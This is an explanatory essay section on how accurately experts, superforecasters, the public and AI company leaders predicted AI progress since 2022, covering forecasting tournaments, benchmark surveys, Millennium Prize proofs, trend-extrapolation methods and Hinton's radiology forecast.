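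In a 2015 Pew survey, about two-thirds of Americans expected robots and computers to do much of the work then done by humans within fifty years, but 80% of workers expected their own occupation to survive in its current form. Both expectations could be right if machines take over a small number of very large occupations. Otherwise, many of the people who expected automation were treating their own occupation as an exception.

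## Since 2022, have lay people, experts, superforecasters or company leaders predicted AI best?

Since 2022, experts have predicted the growth of AI's abilities better than superforecasters or the public, but all three groups underestimated it. The heads of AI companies overestimated it and missed most of their best-known deadlines, though their predictions were usually too early by less time than the experts' were too late.

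### A tournament about more than AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 tournament mentioned in the first section, covered dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its 169 superforecasters and domain experts could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 ranged from bioweapons to the cost of hydrogen, so a participant's overall score covers many topics besides AI.

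The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is the gap between an average performer and someone in the bottom 3%.

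As the first section noted, individual participants still didn't beat "no change" or the trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten "no change", but it didn't beat the trend.

AI did not change slowly. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened on four AI benchmarks.

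| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (a broad exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave every one of these outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. They did worse on climate technology, where they were too optimistic. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper than the superforecasters did, and it cost more than either group expected. Perhaps people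 enter a field because they expect a lot from it, as AI Impacts has suggested about AI researchers. That would have made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

### Scoring the Olympiad medal

The superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of 0.955 (0.977²), and the experts gave it 8.6%, for a score of 0.835 (0.914²). Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 from a 50% forecast.

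The Brier score makes the two groups look almost equally bad because it can't go above 1 and both are close to that limit. The log score has no upper limit, and it is 3.77 for the superforecasters and 2.45 for the experts. The difference between log scores depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the experts gave the medal 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

One medal is weak evidence about who understands AI. Multiplying the ratios for all four benchmarks gives 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts if the outcomes were independent. They weren't, because rapid improvement in language models made all four more likely. The fair figure is between 65 and the ratio for a single benchmark, which ranges from about two to four.

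### A panel of experts and a diligent public

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which forecasts only AI and its effects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each month, panelists answer five or six questions with written resolution rules. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and accurate forecasters can win prizes.

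Most of the public participants had already completed demanding studies for the institute, some lasting several weeks. Murphy and colleagues weighted their answers to match the US population by age, sex, race, income, education and party, but this kind of weighting can't correct for having too many people who enjoy forecasting. The median public participant spent 29 minutes on each survey, so their answers are weak evidence of what someone would tell a pollster on the phone. Murphy and colleagues also found that public participants who had been accurate in other studies did not consistently expect more or less AI progress than those who hadn't.

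Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about powerful AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Correcting for this imbalance made no meaningful difference to the results.

Critics objected to one question in the first survey. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030. Even the slow version included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less progress had no lower option. One of the paper's authors replied that they could still choose "slow" as the closest match.

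A second, more serious criticism was that the paper treated a predicted share of votes as a probability. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the paper reported as a 23% chance. But someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The institute accepted the point and reworded the result. The problem doesn't affect the panel's forecasts of benchmark scores or revenue, which are the ones with results so far.

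### The panel's forecasts against results

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts with events in October 2026. The table combines his figures with the panel's published ones. FrontierMath problems might take a mathematics doctoral student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro problems come from programming contests. The evaluation group METR measures the time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person.

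| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts: 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030. Public: 50% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | On average, well under 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
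| Share of work done with AI's help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes the expert forecast for 2027. AI passed the experts' 2030 forecast for FrontierMath more than four years early. Both the experts and the public were predicting the highest score achieved by 2030, which can't fall below the current record, so the experts' forecast will be at least 19 points too low and the public's at least 44. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts on the panel's questions, but expected slightly less progress.

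Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI. This is right for the benchmarks, but the figure for work is less convincing. Murphy and colleagues explain that the survey showed panelists a starting value of 2%, from an early version of a study. A later version put the share at about 4.1% in November 2024, the middle of a wide range. Panelists who predicted 4% thought AI use would double within about a year. If the later figure is right, it grew by about 40%, so these panelists may have overestimated the growth of AI use while underestimating its level.

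Todd's timing also favors his conclusion, because few forecasts for the end of 2026 could have been proved too high by October. His own forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may still prove too high. LiveCodeBench Pro is the best evidence for his case, because the result passed the forecast a year before the deadline.

Most forecasters on the panel were right not to expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by now, though many people outside the panel expected it to. Todd, who had agreed with the forecasters, says these effects haven't occurred.

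### What 421 enthusiasts expected of 2025

A group of people who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who took a survey around the start of 2025, most of them recruited through X and a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

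Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and the result was 81%. Their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Some had thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, which would suggest that their models were dangerous.

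The respondents did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting value for revenue, as the panel's survey did for AI at work. But Epoch AI calculates that a current value would have raised a typical forecast to no more than about $19 billion. The respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

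Predicting one year ahead is easier than predicting two or five, so these results don't show that enthusiasts are better forecasters than the panel's experts. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

### The Millennium Prize problems

AI's progress in mathematics surprised forecasters most. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a problem of this kind. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. A year earlier, researchers had said 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Despite a year of rapid progress in AI, researchers apparently did not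 expect a solution any earlier.

In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely among themselves, and a quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more.

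The more confident panelists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems and would do it within a year or a year and a half. People later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Doubters quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Many also thought a solution would need new concepts, which they believed current AI couldn't produce.

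Other doubters used the base rate. One solution in 25 years implies a chance of about 9% that anyone, human or machine, would solve another problem between September 2025 and the end of 2027. The panel gave AI alone about the same chance, 10%, so its forecast was less dismissive than it looks.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who publicly predicted what happened next. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 at 7%, an estimate he now calls "woefully off".

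By May 2026, some mathematicians had changed their expectations of AI. It had just disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician wrote that he would have recommended the result to a leading journal "without any hesitation". He bet that progress wasn't about to level off and that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had seemed. He gave no date, but his prediction came true soon afterward.

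On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof and that the company checked it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step.

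OpenAI had started the agents on all six remaining problems a week earlier, after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of them. The agents finished the proof in about 88 hours. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). So even people who had seen the unreleased model and knew far more about it than any outside expert were too pessimistic a few days before the result.

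There is a dispute about credit. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year and had a breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster says that OpenAI began only after hearing about their work, and he asked whether it had trained its model on the pair's sessions with OpenAI's software. The dispute hardly affects how the forecasts should be judged, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had also relied heavily on AI.

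Hundreds of solutions to other open problems followed by October. On November 20, Alpöge, of Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, is another Millennium problem and had been open since 1859. The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day. The researchers' median date for the first such solution was 28 years too late. The forecaster who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem during 2025 was only about eight months too early.

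### What one event can show about a 10% forecast

A well-calibrated forecaster who gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each should expect one of them to happen, so the Navier–Stokes proof alone is not enough to conclude that the panel's 10% was a mistake. The forecast's Brier score is bad, at 0.81, but a good forecaster will sometimes get a score like that.

A single event can still change how much to trust the panel. Suppose someone thought beforehand that the right probability was equally likely to be 10% or 50%. The proof was five times as likely if the right probability was 50%, so that person should now think there is an 83% chance that the panel's forecast was much too low. If the alternative was 20% instead of 50%, the odds in its favor would be only two to one, so one event can't show whether the forecast should have been 20% rather than 10%.

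The panel's 10% forecast runs to the end of 2027, so only the unlikely outcome could have settled it this early.

The Riemann proof makes it harder to argue that Navier–Stokes was an unusually easy target. But it adds less evidence than an independent result would, because both proofs came from the same surge in AI's mathematical ability. The experts' FrontierMath forecast was too low for the same reason, so it also counts against the panel.

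Some of the low forecasts may have reflected the prize rules rather than doubts about AI. LEAP notes that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize, and that many doubters thought this made 2027 nearly impossible whatever AI could do. A panelist who gave 3% for that reason might not have been surprised by the proof. The waiting period does not explain the researchers' date of 2054.

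### What company leaders promised

The heads of AI companies rarely give probabilities, so their predictions need a different kind of score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI and marks each one against a stated rule and dated evidence. Two AI models then check the verdict. By August 2026 it had settled five predictions, and one of them had come true. The September issue had the same five verdicts.

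The table shows three claims that the ledger marks as missed, along with Hassabis's claim about mathematics.

| Claim | Made | Due | What happened | Mark in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Dario Amodei, Anthropic) | 2025 | 2025 | Most code at leading AI companies, but no evidence of 90% overall | False, 1 year |
| AI agents join the workforce (Sam Altman, OpenAI) | 2025 | 2025 | Widely used for programming, little used elsewhere in 2025 | False overall, true for programming |
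| AI is smarter than any single human (Elon Musk, xAI) | 2024 | 2025 | No | False, 1 year |
| DeepMind helps to solve a Millennium problem (Demis Hassabis) | January 2025 | July 2026 | OpenAI solved it in September 2026 | False for DeepMind, 2 months late for AI |

The ledger covers only five predictions, chosen for being high-profile, so its overall hit rate of 20% isn't a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right. The one hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet on the Olympiad gold medal. People can bet on an event they think is unlikely if the odds are good enough, so he may not have predicted the medal.

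Another of the ledger's verdicts confuses capability with deployment. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training new ones. The ledger marks his prediction wrong because the number of US radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The increase shows that his career advice was bad, but hospitals could have hired more radiologists even if software had become better at reading scans.

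Whether Altman's prediction was right depends on the same distinction. In 2025 programmers began giving whole tasks to AI agents, and by September Anthropic's coding agent had annualized revenue of over $500 million. But general-purpose agents that could book a trip or order dinner attracted few regular users. An employer outside the software industry would have been right to call the prediction false.

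### How fast was AI 2027?

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, is easier to score because it contains many numbers. It describes AI taking over programming and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, two of its authors scored its first predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They rated the pace of progress on each measure, where 100% means that it matched the scenario and 50% means that it was half as fast. They found an overall pace of about 65%, which they raised to about 75% in July 2026 as more data arrived.

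At 65% of the scenario's pace, a development it placed one year away would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take 16. The scenario was too fast, but its errors were small compared with those of the AI researchers who expected AI to first solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2054.

Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy around the average. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best real system reached only 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted, but its annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, revenue had outgrown even this scenario. The scenario's figure for the largest AI company was $38 billion, while Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion.

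The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged and which version of the time horizon forecast is scored. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of predictions. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% for February, or 84% using the median. Progress on METR's time horizon kept pace with the model they had intended to use, but it was only 66% as fast as predicted by the graph they published, which contained an error. Some of the shortfall also arose because, as they later concluded, they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. Progress by the end of the year therefore looked much like their original starting point.

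Grading one's own predictions is risky, as Kurzweil's 86% shows, but Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet of their verdicts and used the less flattering average. The scenario described the course of events they considered most likely, but their median dates were later than the scenario's. The 75% pace therefore measures how well the scenario held up more than how accurate its authors' beliefs were.

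### Were the leaders only slightly too early?

Todd argues that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He says that someone who heard them promise something in six months, and expected it in six to 18 months instead, would have done pretty well. The ledger's verdicts don't refute this, because they don't show how late the predicted events were.

Some of the dated claims fit Todd's rule. Hassabis expected a solution within 18 months, and a rival produced one after about 20. *AI 2027* wasn't written by company leaders, but its delays would also fall well within the rule's range. It's less clear whether Amodei's claim fits. His deadline was three to six months away, so under Todd's rule, he would have until about September 2026. He may have been right by then if he meant code at companies like his own, but nobody has shown that AI writes 90% of all code even now.

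Todd's rule also allows for more error than "only a little" suggests. It turns six months into 18, so a forecast can take three times as long as promised. Simon and Newell's chess prediction took 3.9 times as long to come true. The recent delays seem minor mainly because the forecasts were for short periods. A leader who is wrong by the same factor about something ten years away could be twenty years too early.

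The rule also fails for robots, since the million Tesla robotaxis Musk predicted are six years overdue. Todd was writing about 18 months in which software improved unusually fast, and people who always predict fast progress look most accurate in such periods. Company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also have products to sell. A few dozen months of predictions aren't enough to tell whether early access or the incentive to sell influenced their forecasts more.

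For someone making plans, the direction of a forecast's error mattered as much as its size. A company that believed Amodei in early 2025 and stopped hiring programmers would have been short of staff by the autumn. A mathematician who believed the AI researchers' survey would have expected AI to take about thirty years to solve a Millennium problem, when it actually took less than two.

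## What separated accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones?

People who knew the field and extended recent trends have been the best at predicting AI's test scores. The same people did much worse at predicting what would happen outside the laboratory, so accuracy depends on the kind of question as well as the forecaster's skill. The strongest research on forecasting skill comes from politics, where most questions are settled within a year, and only part of it applies to AI.

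### One big idea or many small ones

From the 1980s to the early 2000s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that on average they did little better than guessing, and worse than simple rules such as extending the recent trend. They were hardly more accurate in their own specialties than outside them.

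The experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on what they knew. Tetlock used a questionnaire to sort them into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many ideas and admit doubt more readily. (The labels come from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.) The foxes were more accurate and better calibrated. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialty, perhaps because they knew enough to explain away inconvenient facts.

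Kurzweil looks like a hedgehog, Tetlock's term for a forecaster who relies on one big idea, because Luu blames his low score on assuming that exponential growth will continue. But people who call him a hedgehog today already know how his predictions turned out, while Tetlock measured thinking style separately from accuracy. Hedgehogs also do well when their big idea is right. Demis Hassabis expected AI to keep improving quickly, and his prediction about the Millennium Prize problems was much closer than those of most AI researchers.

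From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers led thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament for a US intelligence research agency. The most accurate 2% became the first superforecasters, and they stayed well ahead in later years, which luck can't explain. The researchers also gave randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training in habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. The trained volunteers' Brier scores were about 10% better. Because these volunteers were chosen at random, this is stronger evidence than any comparison of famous forecasters.

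Most of the tournament's questions, such as whether a leader would fall from power, closed within a year. The volunteers could count earlier cases, and "no change" was often right. Forecasters predicting whether a computer would solve a Millennium Prize problem had no earlier cases to count. Tetlock's political experts had also been close to chance when they looked about five years ahead, a typical range for AI forecasts. Expecting little change works well in short-range politics, but it may also be why superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI's actual benchmark scores less than half the probability that domain experts did.

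### The AI Digest survey

The survey of 421 AI enthusiasts in the previous section is a fairer test than a collection of famous predictions, because everyone answered the same questions in advance. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, kept the survey open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. During those weeks OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model. The table uses Epoch AI's results and o3's scores as the starting point where available. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and the last column shows how often it did.

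| Question | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
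| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

People who forecast AI for a living did well. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third and Peter Wildeford came 14th. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They beat the other respondents most clearly on Cybench and on public concern about technology. These people have both subject knowledge and forecasting practice, so their ranks can't show which helped.

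Knowing a benchmark well can also mislead forecasters. In May 2025, the Epoch AI analyst who later wrote up the survey expected the FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by year's end, and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. About three-quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below, and AI seemed likely to solve most of those. But these levels poorly predicted which problems AI could solve, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

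### Extending the trend

Epoch AI tried to explain the 20-point miss on Cybench by reading the reasons a few dozen respondents gave. It found that many described the test as hard without extending the trend in its scores. This explanation is a guess from a small part of the sample, but it fits the 2022 tournament, in which simple extrapolation beat individual participants.

Some forecasters considered the trend and still guessed too high. On SWE-bench Verified, several argued that scores usually rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve, and they predicted close to 90%, but the score reached only 81%. *AI 2027* also predicted too high a score on this benchmark. On RE-Bench, a few forecasts were above 1.82, the highest average score that the tasks allowed.

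How someone extends a trend can matter as much as whether they do it. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 10% in a year. A straight line adds another eight points and gives 18% next year. The alternative is to take equal steps in log-odds, which means multiplying the odds of success by the same number each year:

- At 2%, the odds are 2 to 98, or 0.0204.
- At 10%, they are 10 to 90, or 0.111, which is 5.44 times as high.
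- Multiplying by 5.44 again gives odds of 0.605.
- Odds of 0.605 correspond to a score of 0.605 ÷ 1.605, or about 38%.

| Year | Straight line | Equal steps in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 18% | 38% |
| 4 | 26% | 77% |
| 5 | 34% | 95% |

The second method produces an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens near 100%. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used one to forecast three of the survey's five benchmarks.

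A straight-line forecast of a benchmark score tends to be too low when the score has just started to rise from the bottom of its range, because progress often speeds up at that point. It also passes 100% if extended far enough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried a version that stops at 0% and 100%. Over a short period in the middle of the range, though, a straight line is hard to improve on.

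A forecast that assumes equal steps in log-odds is very sensitive to small changes in low scores. If the first score in the example had been 1% instead of 2%, the forecast would be 55%, and if it had been 3%, the forecast would be 29%. On a test with 100 problems, each of those changes is a single problem. The same changes would only move the straight-line forecast between 17% and 19%.

Sudden jumps in benchmark scores also made forecasting harder. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24% within about a month when OpenAI announced o3. Another jump of the same size during 2025 would have brought the score to 83% if measured in log-odds, or 46% if measured in percentage points. The actual score was 40.7%. Part of the shortfall came from measurement, because the 24% was OpenAI's own figure and Epoch AI's later tests gave o3 about 19%. The announcement still helped forecasters. Respondents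 who answered before it were about 30% too low on FrontierMath, while those who answered afterward were about 10% too high.

A fitted S-curve can also flatten at the wrong level. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted one to a language model's score on a common-sense benchmark over the first 80,000 steps of training. The curve matched those scores well, but by step 1.4 million it was about 11 points too high. That was a single training run, not several years of progress by competing companies, but the survey's forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were also too high. Progress also varies between benchmarks. During 2025, the odds of success rose about eightfold on Cybench and OSWorld, but only 1.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

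METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so forecasters can't assume a ceiling. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR extended an exponential curve but noted that the beginning of an S-curve looks almost the same. It is nearly impossible to tell when growth will slow until it does. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that an S-curve fits the existing data better. The better fit is weak evidence about the future, because METR had only 12 leading models and a more flexible curve can fit their quirks.

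*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends comparing separate trends, such as computing power, benchmark scores and the length of tasks AI can do, and being less confident when they disagree. This is roughly the approach of Philip Tetlock's "foxes", forecasters who draw on many ideas rather than one. Agreement between these trends is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones would be, because more computing power raises the other two.

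### Knowing how unsure to be

Respondents were well calibrated on the survey's five benchmarks, where 81% of their ranges contained the result, close to the 80% they were aiming for. (Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result after publication, so the OSWorld figure may be slightly off.) They were overconfident about revenue, where only 58% of their ranges contained the result.

Good calibration on the benchmarks may partly be luck, because all the respondents faced the same five outcomes. One more surprise like Cybench would have lowered the figure for everyone. Only about 40% of those who answered a question gave a usable range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

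In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked his readers roughly 30 questions. Readers answered half with the probability of a "yes" and the other half with a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. He had noticed that many people with firm opinions about AI would have been just as sure five years earlier, and completely wrong. He promised to email readers every January from 2026 to 2030 about how their answers were holding up.

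Carlini judged his readers overconfident before most of the answers were known. That can be fair if their ranges conflict. Suppose 40% of readers are 90% sure that a figure will be below 50, and another 40% are 90% sure that it will be above 60. Whatever happens, at least 40% of the readers will be wrong, when only 10% should be at that level of confidence. The conflict doesn't show which readers are wrong, and a group whose ranges all overlap can still be overconfident.

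### Learning from mistakes

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving was the best predictor of who became a superforecaster, about three times as strong as intelligence. But the volunteers they studied learned the outcomes of hundreds of questions. Someone who forecasts AI may learn a dozen outcomes a year, most of them dependent on the same few AI models, and can easily draw the wrong lesson from them.

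Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Anyone who then lowered their benchmark forecasts would have done badly in 2026. By March, her forecast for METR's time horizon already looked too low, and in August she estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected.

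Her probabilities may turn out to be better than that suggests. In each of five areas, Planned Obsolescence named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026 and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If she was well calibrated, about five of the ten should happen. By mid-August AI had clearly done two of them, finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving every problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple story game, and seemed on track to make a short video. The mathematics paper was in dispute, and planning a wedding was still far off.

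The people behind *AI 2027* also changed direction. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked when they expected an AI that could do the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply. During 2025, three of them moved their dates later, closer to FutureSearch's own cautious forecast. In early 2026, two of the three moved theirs earlier again. They were responding to evidence, as Tetlock recommends, but a year of evidence was too little to settle when such an AI would arrive.

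Looking for the type of error seems more useful than adjusting every forecast up or down. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* page lists three types in its own record. Some predictions were too early, such as one in 2023 that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model, which came true after the one-year deadline. The report also underestimated investors' enthusiasm for humanoid robots, and it sometimes picked the right trend but the wrong company, as with Apple and AI that runs on a phone.

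### Test scores and everything else

The survey respondents did worst on questions that depended on people's decisions. One set of questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI raised all three ratings it kept using. The median respondent had given these increases a 60%, 65% and 30% chance, for an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The higher rating on chemical and biological risks surprised respondents most, because they had underestimated how much a model could help people without expert training.

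Epoch AI suggests that people predicted the benchmarks better partly because they had more data to extrapolate from. That is probably right, but the revenue question had data too, and respondents still underestimated revenue by almost half. Many expected it to grow two- or threefold, but it grew nearly fivefold.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though according to The New Republic he added, "It might be 10 years". He also advised that people stop training radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, says the forecast was within Hinton's expertise but the advice was not.

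The forecast was too early but not absurd. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such programs look for one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a different hospital. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists correctly diagnosed 80 to 84% of difficult cases in three areas of the body, while the best general-purpose AI model in each area correctly diagnosed about 30%.

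A year later, a specialized model came much closer to what Hinton had described. *RADAR* was trained on more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans and can look for 146 findings. According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), it performed better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists on scans of 300 patients, and the three who beat it were all senior. Hinton's forecast is therefore about five years late for abdominal scans by his first date and roughly on time by his second. Nobody has shown that it has come true for radiology as a whole.

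The advice was much worse. In 2025 US training programs offered a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, puts the average salary that year at $571,000. Training takes five or six years, so a student who started in 2016 would have finished around 2022, during a shortage of radiologists.

Radiologists stayed in work for several reasons that had little to do with how well AI reads scans. Medicare and Medicaid pay only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Faster scanning also led doctors to order more scans, and caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. In a 2012 study at three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. That figure probably makes the job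 look safer than it is, because the total time includes meals and teaching, as a reader of Works in Progress pointed out.

Some of this was predictable in 2016. US regulators had approved software to help find breast cancer on X-rays in 1998, after it did well in trials, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of mammograms. In a study of 43 clinics, those with the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Anyone who knew this history had good reason to doubt that success in tests would quickly change hospitals.

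Gans and his co-authors made a more accurate forecast than Hinton after they looked into what radiologists do. In *Prediction Machines*, they found his forecast compelling but listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. They understood the job better than Hinton did, although they knew less about neural networks. Brooks had a similar advantage over the car companies' executives because he knew how slowly robots get from the laboratory into daily use.

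Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, which fairly describes his forecast but not his advice.

### How much depends on a few famous people?

Hinton's case shows that a forecaster can be nearly right about a technology and wrong about its use. People still discuss his remark mainly because it failed, so it can't show how often experts make this mistake. Luu's argument that detailed knowledge and honest self-criticism make forecasters more accurate has a similar weakness, since he added his best forecasters after remembering them as accurate.

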